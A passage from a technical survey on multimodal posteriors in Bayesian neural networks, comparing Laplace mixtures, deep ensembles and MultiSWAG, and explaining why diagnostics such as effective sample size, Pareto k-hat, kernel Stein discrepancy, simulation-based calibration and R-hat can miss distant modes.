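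The reason is that Bayes' rule assumes one setting of the weights produced all the data, while stacking allows that a mixture may predict better than any single setting. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, half of the data comes from a distribution centered at 10 and half from the same distribution centered at −10, but the model allows only one center. With 100 observations, the posterior put almost all its probability on the mode near 10. Stacking gave that mode a weight of 0.52, close to the true proportion.

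They also compared ways to weight Laplace approximations at two modes of the posterior over a Gaussian process's three hyperparameters. The process was fitted to 100 noisy measurements of a curve. One mode gave a smoother curve, and the other followed the data more closely. Stacking assigned 300 test points a higher probability than weighting by peak height or by estimated posterior probability. In another example, 30 sampling runs of a topic model of *Pride and Prejudice* ended in different modes. Weighting by estimated marginal likelihood put almost all the weight on one run, often not the one that predicted best, while stacking predicted better than even the best single run.

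Duplicate runs do not affect a stacked prediction, since an extra copy adds no new predictive distribution. But stacking cannot choose between modes that agree on the held-out data and disagree elsewhere. If every measurement in the one-weight model is at x = 0, all weightings of the two modes score the same, although the predictive variance at x = 1 ranges from 0.0025 to about 1 depending on the weights. Yao and colleagues add a term that favors equal weights when the runs have equal effective sample sizes, which is correct here only because the posterior is symmetric. In general, held-out data from familiar inputs provides little information about how to weight modes that disagree at unfamiliar ones.

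### An error bound for the mixture

Egéa and colleagues provide a guarantee for mixtures that use height and curvature weights. They consider posteriors proportional to exp(−n·I(w)), where n grows as the noise shrinks, and measure the error with the Hellinger distance:

d_H(p, q)² = ∫ (√p(w) − √q(w))² dw

This distance runs from 0 to √2 and is never smaller than the total variation distance, so a small value also limits errors in the probability of any interval. For d weights, the bound is

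d_H ≤ 13 d^(3/2) M / (ρ³ √n) + a remainder

where M measures how quickly the curvature changes near the modes, ρ² is the smallest curvature in any direction at any mode, and the remainder shrinks exponentially in a power of n. The error therefore falls as n^(−1/2), the same rate as for a single mode.

The bound requires several conditions:

- The function I has finitely many minima, with neighborhoods that do not overlap.
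- The curvature at every minimum is at least ρ² in every direction, however large n becomes.
- The third derivatives of I are bounded near the minima.
- Away from the minima, the posterior density falls off at least as fast as a sum of Gaussian tails.

The analysis also assumes that all relevant modes are known. Egéa and colleagues name the effect of missed modes as an open question.

Even if all the conditions hold, the guarantee can require a very large n. With seven weights and M = ρ = 1, the main term falls below 0.1 only when n exceeds about 5.8 million. The actual error may be much smaller, since the bound has to hold for every posterior that meets the conditions.

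Overparameterized networks usually violate the curvature condition. In a direction that the data do not constrain, only the prior provides curvature. Because I includes the log prior divided by n, this curvature is α/n, where 1/α is the prior variance. With ρ² = α/n, the main term grows in proportion to n instead of shrinking. The approximation fails even more clearly for the ring-shaped posterior of the earlier two-weight model, which has infinitely many minima. The Hessian at each minimum has a zero eigenvalue, so the Gaussians in the mixture do not exist.

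### Eight modes, one function

Egéa and colleagues test their theory on a tanh network with one input, two hidden units and seven parameters. They generate 100 noisy observations from a network with known parameters and report that the posterior has eight modes. They attribute the modes to the symmetric architecture but do not say whether all eight compute the same function.

The eight modes almost certainly all compute the same function. A layer of two tanh units has 2² × 2! = 8 equivalent weight settings. When the noise is small, the posterior must have a mode close to the true parameters. The two hidden units in the true network differ, and neither is redundant, so this mode has eight distinct copies. The copies are equally high because the prior has the same variance for every parameter. These copies account for all eight modes, so no mode computes a different function.

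Smaller versions of the experiment fit this explanation. When Egéa and colleagues infer only the weights and fix both hidden biases at 3, flipping a unit's signs changes the function, but exchanging the units does not. That leaves two equivalent copies of the solution, which matches the two modes the researchers report.

A single Gaussian at any of the eight modes would therefore make the same predictions as the full mixture. Yet an approximation that matches one mode perfectly has a Hellinger distance of 1.14 from the posterior, close to the maximum of 1.41. The experiment supports the theory's account of weight space, but it cannot show any gain in prediction from covering more modes.

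The mixture was a useful starting point for exact sampling. Importance sampling draws weights from the mixture and reweights each draw by the ratio of the posterior density to the mixture density. This corrects errors in the shape and weight of every mode the mixture covers. With 1,000 draws, the fraction of draws lost to uneven reweighting fell in proportion to 1/n. Drawing from the prior instead becomes less efficient as n grows, because fewer draws land near a mode.

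### Gains on image classifiers in 2021

Wilson and Izmailov introduced a related mixture, MultiSWAG, in 2020. It builds on SWAG, which records a network's weights at intervals during training and fits a Gaussian to them. MultiSWAG does this for several independently trained networks. The spread of each Gaussian comes from how the weights vary during training, not from the Hessian.

Eschenhagen and colleagues compared MultiSWAG with a mixture of last-layer Laplace approximations, using five networks trained on CIFAR-10. The table shows each method's AUROC, in percent, for distinguishing CIFAR-10 test images from three other kinds of image.

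| Method | House numbers | Classrooms | CIFAR-100 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 91.7 | 94.3 | 90.0 |
| One last-layer Laplace approximation | 93.6 | 95.4 | 90.8 |
| Deep ensemble | 95.4 | 96.0 | 91.3 |
| MultiSWAG | 95.6 | 95.6 | 91.1 |
| Mixture of Laplace approximations | 96.2 | 96.9 | 92.0 |

For house numbers, adding a Gaussian to one network gained 1.9 points, adding more networks gained 3.7, and doing both gained 4.5. The combined gain is larger than either gain alone but smaller than their sum of 5.6, so the two sources of uncertainty overlap only in part.

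On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, one last-layer Laplace approximation did better than the deep ensemble. Eschenhagen and colleagues conclude that covering several modes cannot be the only reason ensembles usually outperform single-network methods. On corrupted ImageNet photographs, a mixture with three networks assigned the correct classes about the same probability as the deep ensemble did. The mixture was better calibrated than the ensemble under heavy corruption but worse under light corruption, possibly because it made already cautious predictions even less confident.

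The comparison somewhat favors the Laplace methods over the plain ensemble, because Eschenhagen and colleagues tuned the width of the prior on 2,000 images from the test set, while the ensemble had no corresponding setting to tune. MultiSWAG was much slower than the other methods, taking 114 seconds to predict the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 4.0 for the Laplace mixture and 3.8 for the deep ensemble.

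### A broader evaluation in 2023

*Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of single-mode approximations, both alone and in ensembles. It also measured how far each method's predictions on CIFAR-10 were from the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples of Izmailov and colleagues. The table covers ordinary test images, and lower is better in the last three columns.

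| Method | Accuracy | Average negative log probability | Calibration error | Total variation from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 92.5% | 0.296 | 0.045 | 0.172 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4% | 0.282 | 0.040 | 0.169 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 0.250 | 0.042 | 0.130 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 0.174 | 0.010 | 0.144 |
| Mixture of last-layer Laplace | 94.5% | 0.174 | 0.012 | 0.142 |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0% | 0.258 | 0.099 | 0.107 |
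| HMC | 90.3% | 0.320 | 0.069 | 0 |

SWAG came closer to HMC than the deep ensemble did, although it describes only one mode. Under the heaviest corruption, its distance from HMC was 0.277, compared with 0.310 for the ensemble. Describing one mode well can therefore matter as much as covering several. The last-layer Laplace approximation, which here used only the diagonal of the curvature matrix, added almost nothing to a single network or an ensemble.

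MultiSWAG was the closest method to HMC in the table but had the largest calibration error, because it was underconfident. HMC was underconfident too, so some of their agreement may reflect this shared tendency rather than a better description of the posterior. HMC is also an imperfect reference, since its chains disagreed with one another on corrupted images.

Seligmann and colleagues also used six datasets with realistic differences between the training and test data. One task was to estimate household wealth in African regions from satellite images. They measured calibration as the average gap between the intended and actual coverage of the prediction intervals. The gap was 0.382 for a single network and 0.387 with a last-layer Laplace approximation, but 0.283 for a deep ensemble and 0.265 for the Laplace mixture. Most of the improvement came from using several networks, and even the mixture's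 intervals were much too narrow.

Combining poor approximations does not necessarily produce a good one. In a task of classifying buildings and land use, a single network was 31.0 percent accurate in its worst region. A last-layer Laplace approximation reduced this to 21.2 percent, and a mixture of these approximations raised it only to 30.1 percent. A deep ensemble reached 34.2 percent. Using 100 samples instead of 10 barely changed the Laplace results.

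### Fine-tuned language models

The gains disappeared when Seligmann and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a language model small by current standards. One task was to identify toxic comments, with accuracy measured on the demographic group where the model did worst. A single network scored 42.0 percent and a deep ensemble 41.9 percent. A last-layer Laplace approximation scored 42.4 percent and a mixture of such approximations 42.0 percent. Mean-field variational inference on the last layer reached 53.7 percent with one network, and an ensemble of such networks did no better.

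Seligmann and colleagues suspect that the networks ended in the same posterior mode because they all started from the same pretrained weights. But a shared starting point is not enough to explain the result, because ensembles improved their image classifiers, which also started from shared pretrained weights with only the last layer initialized at random. Training length is also an unlikely explanation, since the language model received about 84,000 updates and one of the image classifiers about 97,000. The researchers consider the task and architecture more likely causes.

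If the networks did end in the same mode, the posterior may still have other modes that fine-tuning failed to find. Fine-tuning with small steps may never leave the region around the pretrained weights. An ensemble whose members agree for this reason could be as overconfident as any single member.

### Do the gains come from covering the posterior?

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as one network and needs about five times the computation. In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022), Abe, Buchanan and colleagues argue that a larger single network can match an ensemble's improvements in accuracy, uncertainty estimates and robustness. They found that an ensemble's performance on unfamiliar data depends largely on its performance on familiar data, and that disagreement among its members adds little.

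This is a strong objection to using better test scores as evidence of missing modes, but it does not show that one mode describes the posterior adequately. A larger network is a different model with its own posterior, and it can predict better than the smaller network's exact Bayesian average. Comparing test scores cannot show whether the smaller network's other modes make different predictions.

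Sampling studies separate the two effects somewhat better because they can compare one chain with several chains of the same network. In Sommer and colleagues' 2025 results, one chain achieved anywhere from very little to nearly all of the total gain, depending on the network and dataset.

Researchers also disagree about whether a deep ensemble approximates the posterior. Wilson and Izmailov consider it an approximate Bayesian average because it combines several weight settings that fit the data well. *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods* (Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2023) puts ensembles and Bayesian methods in one mathematical framework, as different ways of adjusting a distribution over weights to reduce an objective. Ordinary ensemble training lacks the term that would keep this distribution from collapsing onto individual minima.

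In the one-weight model, training ends at the peak with the same sign as the starting weight. If the starting weights come from a Gaussian with mean 0.5 and variance 1, about 69 percent of the networks end at w = 1, although the posterior gives each mode half of the probability. Training more networks only tends to bring the share closer to 69 percent. The share of ensemble members that make a prediction therefore depends on how training starts, and may differ from the posterior probability of that prediction.

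## Tests on a single approximation, and why they can miss a distant mode

Training an ensemble takes several runs, so it would be useful to know from one run whether another mode matters. Several standard tests score the quality of a finished approximation, but most evaluate the posterior only at weight settings drawn from that approximation. These draws almost never land near a distant mode.

In the earlier example, the prediction equals a single weight w, whose posterior has Gaussian modes at +1 (60 percent) and −1 (40 percent), each with a standard deviation of 0.2. Here, the approximation q fits the mode at +1 perfectly.

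### Importance weights and effective sample size

The inputs are S draws from q and, for each draw, the importance weight

r(w) = p(D | w) p(w) / q(w)

The numerator is the posterior density without its normalizing constant, the marginal likelihood Z = p(D). If q were the exact posterior, every weight would equal Z. In general, the average weight is an estimate of Z, and the variation among the weights gives the effective sample size, here as a fraction of S:

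ESS = (Σ r)² / (S Σ r²)

This equals 1 if all the weights are the same and falls to 1/S if a single draw dominates.

In the example, dividing the two densities gives

r(w) = Z (0.6 + 0.4 e^(−50w))

At w = 1 the second term is negligible. A draw has about a three in ten million chance of reaching the midpoint between the modes, five standard deviations away, and even there the weight is only Z, compared with 0.6Z at w = 1. Among 10,000 draws, the lowest is usually near 0.26, where the second term is about one millionth. The effective sample size is therefore almost 100 percent, and the estimated normalizing constant is 0.6Z.

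Z is unknown, so nobody can see that the estimate is too low. The average importance weight is an unbiased estimate of Z, but the missing 0.4Z comes from draws around w = −1, and only about one draw in 10²³ falls that far out. A second Gaussian fitted at −1 would give an estimate of 0.4Z, which would differ from the first estimate and reveal the problem. But if the modes had equal mass, both Gaussians would give 0.5Z, and the estimates would agree even though both were too low.

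Xu (2026) proves a general version of this result in *Mode Collapse Is Cheap to Detect*. If an approximation covers only part of the posterior, the average weight estimates Z multiplied by the share it covers. If its density there is also within 5 percent of the correct shape, the effective sample size is at least 82 percent, however small that share is. In a test with eight Gaussian modes in 16 dimensions, an exact fit to one mode had an effective sample size of 98 to nearly 100 percent but missed 87 percent of the probability.

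The effective sample size does fall if an approximation reaches every mode but weights them incorrectly. For example, an approximation that gives equal weight to two modes whose true weights are 0.99 and 0.01 has an effective sample size of 51 percent. In that case the estimate of Z is correct, so comparing it with an independent estimate would not reveal the error.

### Pareto k-hat

An effective sample size can look too good if very large importance weights are possible but none has occurred yet. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, address this by fitting a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest weights (300 of them for 10,000 draws). The fitted shape parameter, k-hat, measures how heavy the upper tail is. The weights have finite variance if the true k is below 0.5. The paper treats k-hat values up to 0.7 as usable and higher ones as a sign that the approximation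 is unreliable.

A Gaussian that is too narrow illustrates the scale. If the posterior is a Gaussian with standard deviation s and the approximation has the same center but a smaller standard deviation t, then

k = 1 − (t/s)²

An approximation half as wide as the posterior has k = 0.75, which is above the warning threshold.

For the perfect fit to one of two modes, k is 0, the best value on this scale, because every power of the importance weights has a finite average. The 2018 paper gives a similar example, in which the modes hold 0.8 and 0.2 of the probability, and describes k-hat as a local diagnostic for this reason.

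The fitted k-hat can differ from the theoretical k. The Pareto fit depends only on the relative sizes of the differences among the largest weights, so if the Gaussian fit its own mode perfectly, k-hat could reflect the second mode's effect in the seventh decimal place of the weights. But any realistic misfit hides this effect. If the Gaussian is 1 percent too wide, the largest weights all come from draws near its center, and k-hat is negative.

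Yao and colleagues expect a missing mode to raise k-hat in most real problems. In their cancer classification model with 7,129 inputs, variational inference missed one of two modes in the distribution of a scale parameter, and k-hat was 9.8. A Gaussian also fits other features of that model badly, so the missing mode may not be the only cause. Still, k-hat can detect modes that are close together. If the two modes in the example were only four standard deviations apart, about 230 of 10,000 draws would pass the midpoint, and the largest weight would be hundreds of times the typical weight.

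### Kernel Stein discrepancy

The kernel Stein discrepancy avoids the unknown constant by using the score, the gradient of the log density. Multiplying a density by a constant adds a constant to its logarithm, so the gradient doesn't change. *A Kernelized Stein Discrepancy for Goodness-of-fit Tests and Model Evaluation* (2016) introduced the measure as a test of fit. The test takes draws from q and the posterior's score at each draw, and combines them into one number using a kernel, which measures how close two draws are. A value near zero suggests a good fit.

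The same property makes the test insensitive to distant modes. Around w = 1 the posterior is 0.6 times the density of q, and the factor of 0.6 disappears from the gradient of the log density, so the two scores agree wherever q has draws.

Wenliang and Kanagawa (2020), in *Blindness of score-based methods to isolated components and mixing proportions*, analyze this with the Fisher divergence, half the average squared difference between the two scores:

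J = ½ E_q ‖∇ log q(w) − ∇ log p(w | D)‖²

Under suitable conditions, a small value of the divergence J guarantees a small Stein discrepancy. But J provably approaches zero as two Gaussian modes move apart, whatever their weights. In one example, J was 0.000000055 for an approximation that covered half the probability, and still only 0.0000016 for one that covered 0.1 percent.

Two distributions with the same modes in different proportions also have almost the same score. As a result, a procedure in *Kernel Stein Discrepancy thinning* (2023) that used the discrepancy to select 300 representative points from 3,000 took about half of them from each of two modes, although the correct proportions were different.

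Wenliang and Kanagawa propose adding noise to the draws and flattening the posterior to match. This makes the test more sensitive to a missing mode, but it still does not reliably identify the mode weights, and it can no longer distinguish two Gaussians of different widths. They therefore suggest using the modified test after the ordinary one. The choice of kernel also matters. In an experiment in *Controlling Moments with Kernel Stein Discrepancies* (2022), one kernel detected an underrepresented mode more reliably than another. *A Diffusive Classification Loss for Learning Energy-based Generative Models* (2026) shows that comparing second derivatives as well does not solve the problem, because the second derivative of a constant is also zero.

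### Errors near the fitted mode

All three tests can detect errors close to the fitted mode. The table compares the perfect fit to one of two modes with three flawed fits to a posterior whose only mode is at 1. The effective sample sizes are typical for 10,000 draws, and the last two columns give exact values.

| Posterior | Gaussian being tested | Effective sample size | k | Fisher divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
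| Two modes | Perfect fit to the mode at 1 | 100% | 0 | 0.0002 |
| One mode | 10 percent too wide | 98% | 0 | 0.46 |
| One mode | Off center by one standard deviation | 37% | 0 | 12.5 |
| One mode | Half as wide as it should be | About 15%, unstable | 0.75 | 28 |

The Fisher divergence is about 2,000 times as large for a Gaussian that is 10 percent too wide as for one that leaves out 40 percent of the posterior.

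Skewed and curved posteriors also give uneven importance weights. A model of test results from eight schools has a funnel-shaped posterior, and Yao and colleagues obtained a k-hat of 1.00 for its variational Gaussian. Rewriting the model in different variables made the posterior closer to a Gaussian and lowered k-hat to 0.64. The flat directions that cause sampled Laplace to underfit also affect the tests, because many draws along them have almost no posterior probability.

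Recent tests for the Laplace approximation check for the same kind of error. *Automatic Laplace Collapsed Sampling* (2026) draws samples from the Gaussian and reports the effective sample size. The effective sample size was 100 percent for three models where the approximation is exact, but in another experiment it was far lower in the region responsible for an error of 0.74 nats in the log marginal likelihood.

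The test in *A probabilistic diagnostic for Laplace approximations* (McDonald and Campbell, 2024) evaluates the posterior density at a few chosen points instead of at random draws. It estimates the density's integral from these values with a Gaussian process, and rejects the Laplace approximation if the approximation's value for the integral lies outside the resulting 95 percent interval. McDonald and Campbell calibrate the test to tolerate small departures from a Gaussian. In two dimensions, it uses 13 points, at the mode and up to three standard deviations from it along the main axes. A similar grid around w = 1 would extend only from 0.4 to 1.6, so the mode at −1 would not affect the result.

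In large networks, small local errors are enough to make an approximation fail tests based on importance weights. If a Gaussian is 10 percent too wide in every direction, its effective sample size is 98 percent with one network weight, 22 percent with 100 and about 0.00002 percent with 1,000. A bad result is therefore almost inevitable for a network with hundreds of thousands of weights, and it is weak evidence about other modes. It may also be a poor guide to the accuracy of the quantity of interest. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), an astronomy paper, reports that k-hat was not effective for judging its approximations, at least for estimating supernova distances.

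### Held-out likelihood and calibration

Tests on held-out data use only the model's predictions, so they avoid the problem of having a large number of weights. The test log-likelihood is the average log probability density that the predictive distribution gives to held-out outcomes. A calibration test measures how often the outcomes fall inside the prediction intervals. For example, 95 percent intervals should contain 95 percent of the outcomes. Both tests can detect predictions that are too confident or too cautious on the test data.

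Tests on a single approximation cannot detect a disagreement between modes at inputs that the test data do not include. In the one-weight model f(x; w) = w² + wx, suppose the true weight is −1 but training finds w = 1. At x = 0.05, where the two functions nearly agree, the linearized Laplace interval contains about 96 percent of the outcomes. At x = 1 it contains almost none. If the test inputs resemble the training input x = 0, the approximation passes. The problem is general because both modes fit the training data and therefore tend to agree at similar inputs.

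Testing at x = 1 would reveal the error in this case. But if the true weight were 1, the same approximation would pass at x = 1 too, even though the training data made both signs equally probable. A calibration test compares predictions with actual outcomes, so it cannot measure how uncertain the predictions should have been given only the training data.

A worse approximation of the posterior can have a higher test log-likelihood. In *Quality of Uncertainty Quantification for Bayesian Neural Network Inference*, Yao, Pan and colleagues (2019) trained small networks on data with no examples between −1 and 1. HMC gave wide intervals in this gap, while an approximate method called probabilistic backpropagation gave almost the same average prediction with much narrower intervals. On test inputs spread evenly from −4 to 4, the approximation had a test log-likelihood of −0.25, compared with −0.42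 for HMC. The true function stayed close to the average prediction in the gap, so the narrower intervals raised the approximation's score.

The scores were more informative on a second dataset, which better matched the uncertainty in the model. It had a few training examples in the sparse region, and its test inputs covered that region too. HMC scored −1.40, while most of the approximations scored between −3.6 and −107. One approximate sampler still scored slightly higher than HMC, at −1.27.

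A posterior that is too wide can also improve the score. Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2022), in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?*, fitted a linear model that assumed constant noise to data whose noise varied. Widening the posterior made the predictions cover more of the data and raised the test log-likelihood. The exact 95 percent interval for the slope was 0.63 to 1.07, but the approximation with the best score gave −0.29 to 1.99, which would leave the sign of the slope in doubt.

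Held-out data is still useful when the aim is to predict similar data. Deshpande and colleagues explain that the test log-likelihood estimates how close the predictive distribution is to the true distribution of outcomes. This is different from how close the approximation is to the exact posterior, and even the exact posterior can predict badly if the model is wrong.

### Simulation-based calibration

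Simulation-based calibration tests the fitting method on artificial data for which the true weights are known. *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (2018) describes it as a general check for any algorithm that can produce posterior samples. It works as follows:

1. Draw a weight setting from the prior.
2. Simulate a training set from the network with those weights.
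3. Fit the approximation to the simulated data.
4. Record the fraction of draws from the approximation that lie below the true value.
5. Repeat many times and check whether the recorded fractions are uniform between 0 and 1.

If the approximation always equals the exact posterior, the true value is equally likely to have any rank among the draws, so the fractions are uniform. Intervals that are too narrow produce too many fractions near 0 and 1, and a consistent bias shifts the fractions toward 0 or toward 1.

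Because the true weights come from the prior, they can lie in a mode that the approximation misses. In the one-weight model with a measurement at x = 0, training from a random start finds the wrong sign in about half of the simulations. All the draws then lie on the same side of the true weight, so the fraction is 0 or 1. A few dozen simulations would reveal this.

The result depends on which quantity we rank, as *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (2022) emphasizes. Ranking individual weights causes false alarms in ordinary networks, because training can find an equivalent copy of the true network with different weights. Ranking the log-likelihood of the training data avoids this problem and combines all the weights in one number. But in the one-weight model, the log-likelihood is the same at w = 1 and w = −1, so the test would pass. Ranking the network's output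 at x = 1 avoids both problems, because equivalent copies give the same output, while w = 1 and w = −1 give different outputs.

The variational version that Yao and colleagues proposed in 2018 checks only whether the fractions are symmetric around one half. They expect it to reveal a missing mode unless the prior is too restrictive. It would miss the mode in the one-weight model, because about a quarter of the fractions would be 0 and another quarter 1, which is symmetric. The same fractions would fail the full test for uniformity.

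The main obstacle for neural networks is that every simulation requires training a network. The test also averages over datasets simulated from the prior, and most of them may be unlike the real one. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with 50 groups of five observations. With 500 simulated datasets, the ordinary test found no problem with either of two ways of writing the model, but each version gave biased results for one of two specific datasets.

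Their alternative, posterior simulation-based calibration, focuses on the observed dataset. It draws the "true" weights from the fitted approximation instead of the prior, simulates additional data, and refits the approximation to the original and simulated data together. In the example with 50 groups, this test detected both problems.

For a missing mode, however, this loses the advantage of starting from the prior. Säilynoja and colleagues argue that a biased approximation is very unlikely to remain consistent when more data arrive, but one restricted to positive w does, because it behaves like the exact posterior under a prior that allows only positive weights. If every refit starts from the weights already found, more measurements at x = 0 lead back to w = 1 and the test passes. Starting the refits from random weights reveals the other mode, because about half of them then end near −1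 and the test fails.

### Searching for missing modes

Xu's proposed test searches for modes explicitly, by starting many optimizations from widely spread points and merging runs that end in the same mode. It then estimates each mode's weight from its height and curvature, and compares this weight with the share of the approximation's draws that lie closest to that mode. From this comparison, it estimates how much probability the approximation leaves out or underweights. On two test problems with 32 modes in 16 dimensions, the average error was about 0.001, and the test took 2.7 percent as much computation as training the approximation.

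The test takes more computation as the dimension grows because it needs the full curvature matrix at each mode. Xu estimates that it would take as much computation as training at around 700 dimensions, far fewer than most networks have. The test would also count equivalent modes as missing. A tanh network with two hidden units has eight equivalent modes, so a perfect fit to one would appear to miss 87.5 percent of the posterior, even though its predictions would be exactly right. A version for neural networks would have to compare predictions as well as weights.

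The search can also miss modes that optimization rarely reaches. Xu checks for this by comparing the modes found from all the starting points with those found from a quarter of them. Of 60 test runs, 16 passed this check, and 15 of those estimated the missing probability to within 0.01. But a mode that no run has reached affects neither the estimate nor the check. Xu proves that no test based on finitely many evaluations of the posterior density and its first two derivatives can rule out such a mode, because it could lie far enough from every evaluated point to leave the measured values practically unchanged.

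## Tests that compare independently trained networks

A search for other modes of a neural network has to compare predictions, because distant weight settings are often copies of the same function. The simplest search is to train the network several times and look for inputs where the results disagree:

1. Train K networks on the same data from different random starts, until the regularized training loss of each stops falling. Keep the networks whose final losses are equal.
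2. Compare their outputs at training inputs, at held-out inputs and at inputs unlike the training data.
3. Draw weight settings from the neighborhood of each network. At each input, compare the variance between runs with the variance within them.
4. Where the runs disagree, check whether their outputs form separate clusters.
5. Look for weights between the solutions that fit equally well, and see whether their predictions fill the gap.
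6. Estimate the weight of each mode before treating it as important.

The losses in the first step have to be equal in total, not just on average, because small differences per example add up over a large training set. Two training curves that look identical on a plot can therefore belong to modes with very different posterior weights.

The comparison must also use the training loss, because the posterior depends only on the prior and the training data. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) and *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) both study sets of nearly equivalent models, but they define equivalence by performance on held-out or test data, which makes sense for choosing a model to deploy.

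Training inputs serve as a control in the second step. If the noise is small and the losses are equal, the networks should agree there. Large disagreement at training inputs usually means training has not finished.

### How many runs are enough?

If each training run has probability q of ending in a second mode, K independent runs all miss it with probability (1 − q)ᴷ. For q = 0.2, five runs all miss it 33 percent of the time, and fourteen runs all miss it 4 percent of the time.

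| Chance of reaching the second mode per run | All 5 runs miss it | All 14 runs miss it | Runs needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | under 0.01% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 4% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 23% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 49% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 87% | 299 |

Nobody knows q in advance, but the same formula gives an upper limit after the runs. If 50 runs all end in the same mode, the 95 percent upper confidence limit for q is 5.8 percent. For an ensemble of five, the limit is 45 percent, so agreement among its members is only weak evidence that q is small.

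These limits apply to how often training reaches a mode, not to the mode's posterior probability.

### Disagreement between random starts

Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, compared networks trained from different random starts with networks sampled around a single solution. They trained three convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64, 71 and 90 percent. Networks from different starts had almost orthogonal weight vectors, and every pair differed in its predictions by about the same amount.

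The samples around one solution came from steps in random directions, dropout (which switches off random units), and two Gaussians fitted to the weights from the last part of training. These samples could be far from the trained network in weight space, but their predictions stayed similar to that network's.

The difference was clearest on photographs of house numbers, which the networks had not trained on. The table shows the divergence among five networks of each kind. This measure is proportional to the mutual information between weights and predictions.

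| Source of the five networks | Divergence on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Different random starts | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Different points in one training run | 0.153 |
| Gaussian with five principal directions | 0.087 |
| Gaussian with independent weights | 0.034 |

This is good evidence that local samples can miss a large part of the disagreement between trained networks. It is weaker evidence about the Laplace approximation, which Fort and colleagues did not test. The width of their Gaussians depends on how much the weights moved late in training, and samples from a narrow Gaussian give similar predictions whatever the shape of the posterior.

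The result also casts doubt on using dropout to look for alternative networks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes dropout as a way to produce nearly equivalent networks with much less computation than repeated training. But if dropout samples stay close to the original network's predictions, they are a poor way to find a second mode.

### Equal accuracy, different behavior

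In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) applied a similar procedure to large networks. They retrained each network with small changes, usually just a new random seed, confirmed that held-out accuracy stayed the same, and tested the networks on data that differed from the training data.

In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. All had a held-out accuracy close to 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict which copies would do better on the altered ones.

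Two copies disagreed on average on 16 percent of ordinary ImageNet test images and 51 percent of the images in ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. Much of this increase reflects lower accuracy, because networks that make more mistakes have more chances to make different ones. Fort and colleagues correct for this by dividing the disagreement by the error rate. The result is 0.66 for ImageNet and 0.69 for ObjectNet, so the networks' mistakes were hardly more varied on ObjectNet.

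The choice of test inputs can determine whether a comparison reveals a difference between networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, changing only the random start of the final training stage. Two of the networks had almost identical calibration on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different calibration curves on a fifth type, so a test set from the first four would have missed the difference.

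### R-hat on predictions

Disagreement between runs is evidence of a missing mode only if it is large compared with the uncertainty around each run. Suppose run k gives S draws of the output at one input, with mean mₖ and variance sₖ², and let m be the average of the run means. The variances within and between runs are

W = (1/K) Σₖ sₖ²

V = (1/(K − 1)) Σₖ (mₖ − m)²

and R-hat, in the form that Sommer and colleagues give, is equivalent to

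R-hat = √( (S − 1)/S + V/W )

For long runs, R-hat is therefore close to √(1 + V/W), and it contains the same information as the ratio V/W.

If two runs are stuck at +1 and −1, their average is 0 and the variance between their means is V = (1² + 1²)/1 = 2. Each run has a standard deviation of 0.2, so the variance within each run is 0.04, and V is 50 times that. With 1,000 draws per run, R-hat is √(0.999 + 50), or about 7.1. If both runs had ended at +1, R-hat would be close to 1.

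The size of R-hat depends on how the runs happen to divide. If four of five runs end at +1 and one at −1, the ratio falls to 20 and R-hat to 4.6, although the posterior is the same. The usual modern version also splits each run in half and replaces the values with their ranks, rescaled to a Gaussian. For the two stuck runs, it gives about 1.8 and would give the same value if they were further apart, so it is good for detecting that runs disagree but does not measure by how much.

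The quantity used to compute R-hat matters more than the version of the formula. As in simulation-based calibration, using the weights can raise false alarms, and using the training likelihood can hide a real difference. Sommer and colleagues describe a version that draws an outcome from each sampled network's predictive distribution, but the noise in those draws can also hide a difference. For the two stuck runs, noise with a standard deviation of 1 would lower R-hat from 7.1 to 1.7. Using the output f(x; w) before noise is added avoids all three problems, as long as the inputs include some where the modes could disagree.

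*Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik, 2026) reports R-hat for the outputs of small networks with 16 hidden units. The highest value across four priors and three training set sizes was 1.021, although other diagnostics for the weights looked worse. But in the published code, the output variable contains predictions at the training inputs, where separate modes tend to agree. The low values therefore show that the runs fit the training data in the same way, but not whether their predictions agree at other inputs.

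An ordinary trained network gives only one output per input, so W must be estimated separately. A linearized Laplace approximation around each network gives W as J(x) Σ J(x)ᵀ. A short sampling run from each network also works but is slower. If five networks were independent draws from one Gaussian mode and W were exact, V/W would exceed 2.4 at about 5 percent of inputs. A ratio of 3 at a few inputs out of thousands is therefore unremarkable, but a ratio of 50 would be too large to explain by chance under these assumptions.

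### Clusters, and what lies between them

A high ratio can come from two separate groups of predictions or from one broad range. Hartigan's dip test (1985) is a standard way to distinguish the two. It finds the single-peaked distribution closest to the observed values and measures the largest gap between its cumulative distribution function and theirs. The test then compares this gap, called the dip, with the dips of random samples of the same size from a uniform distribution.

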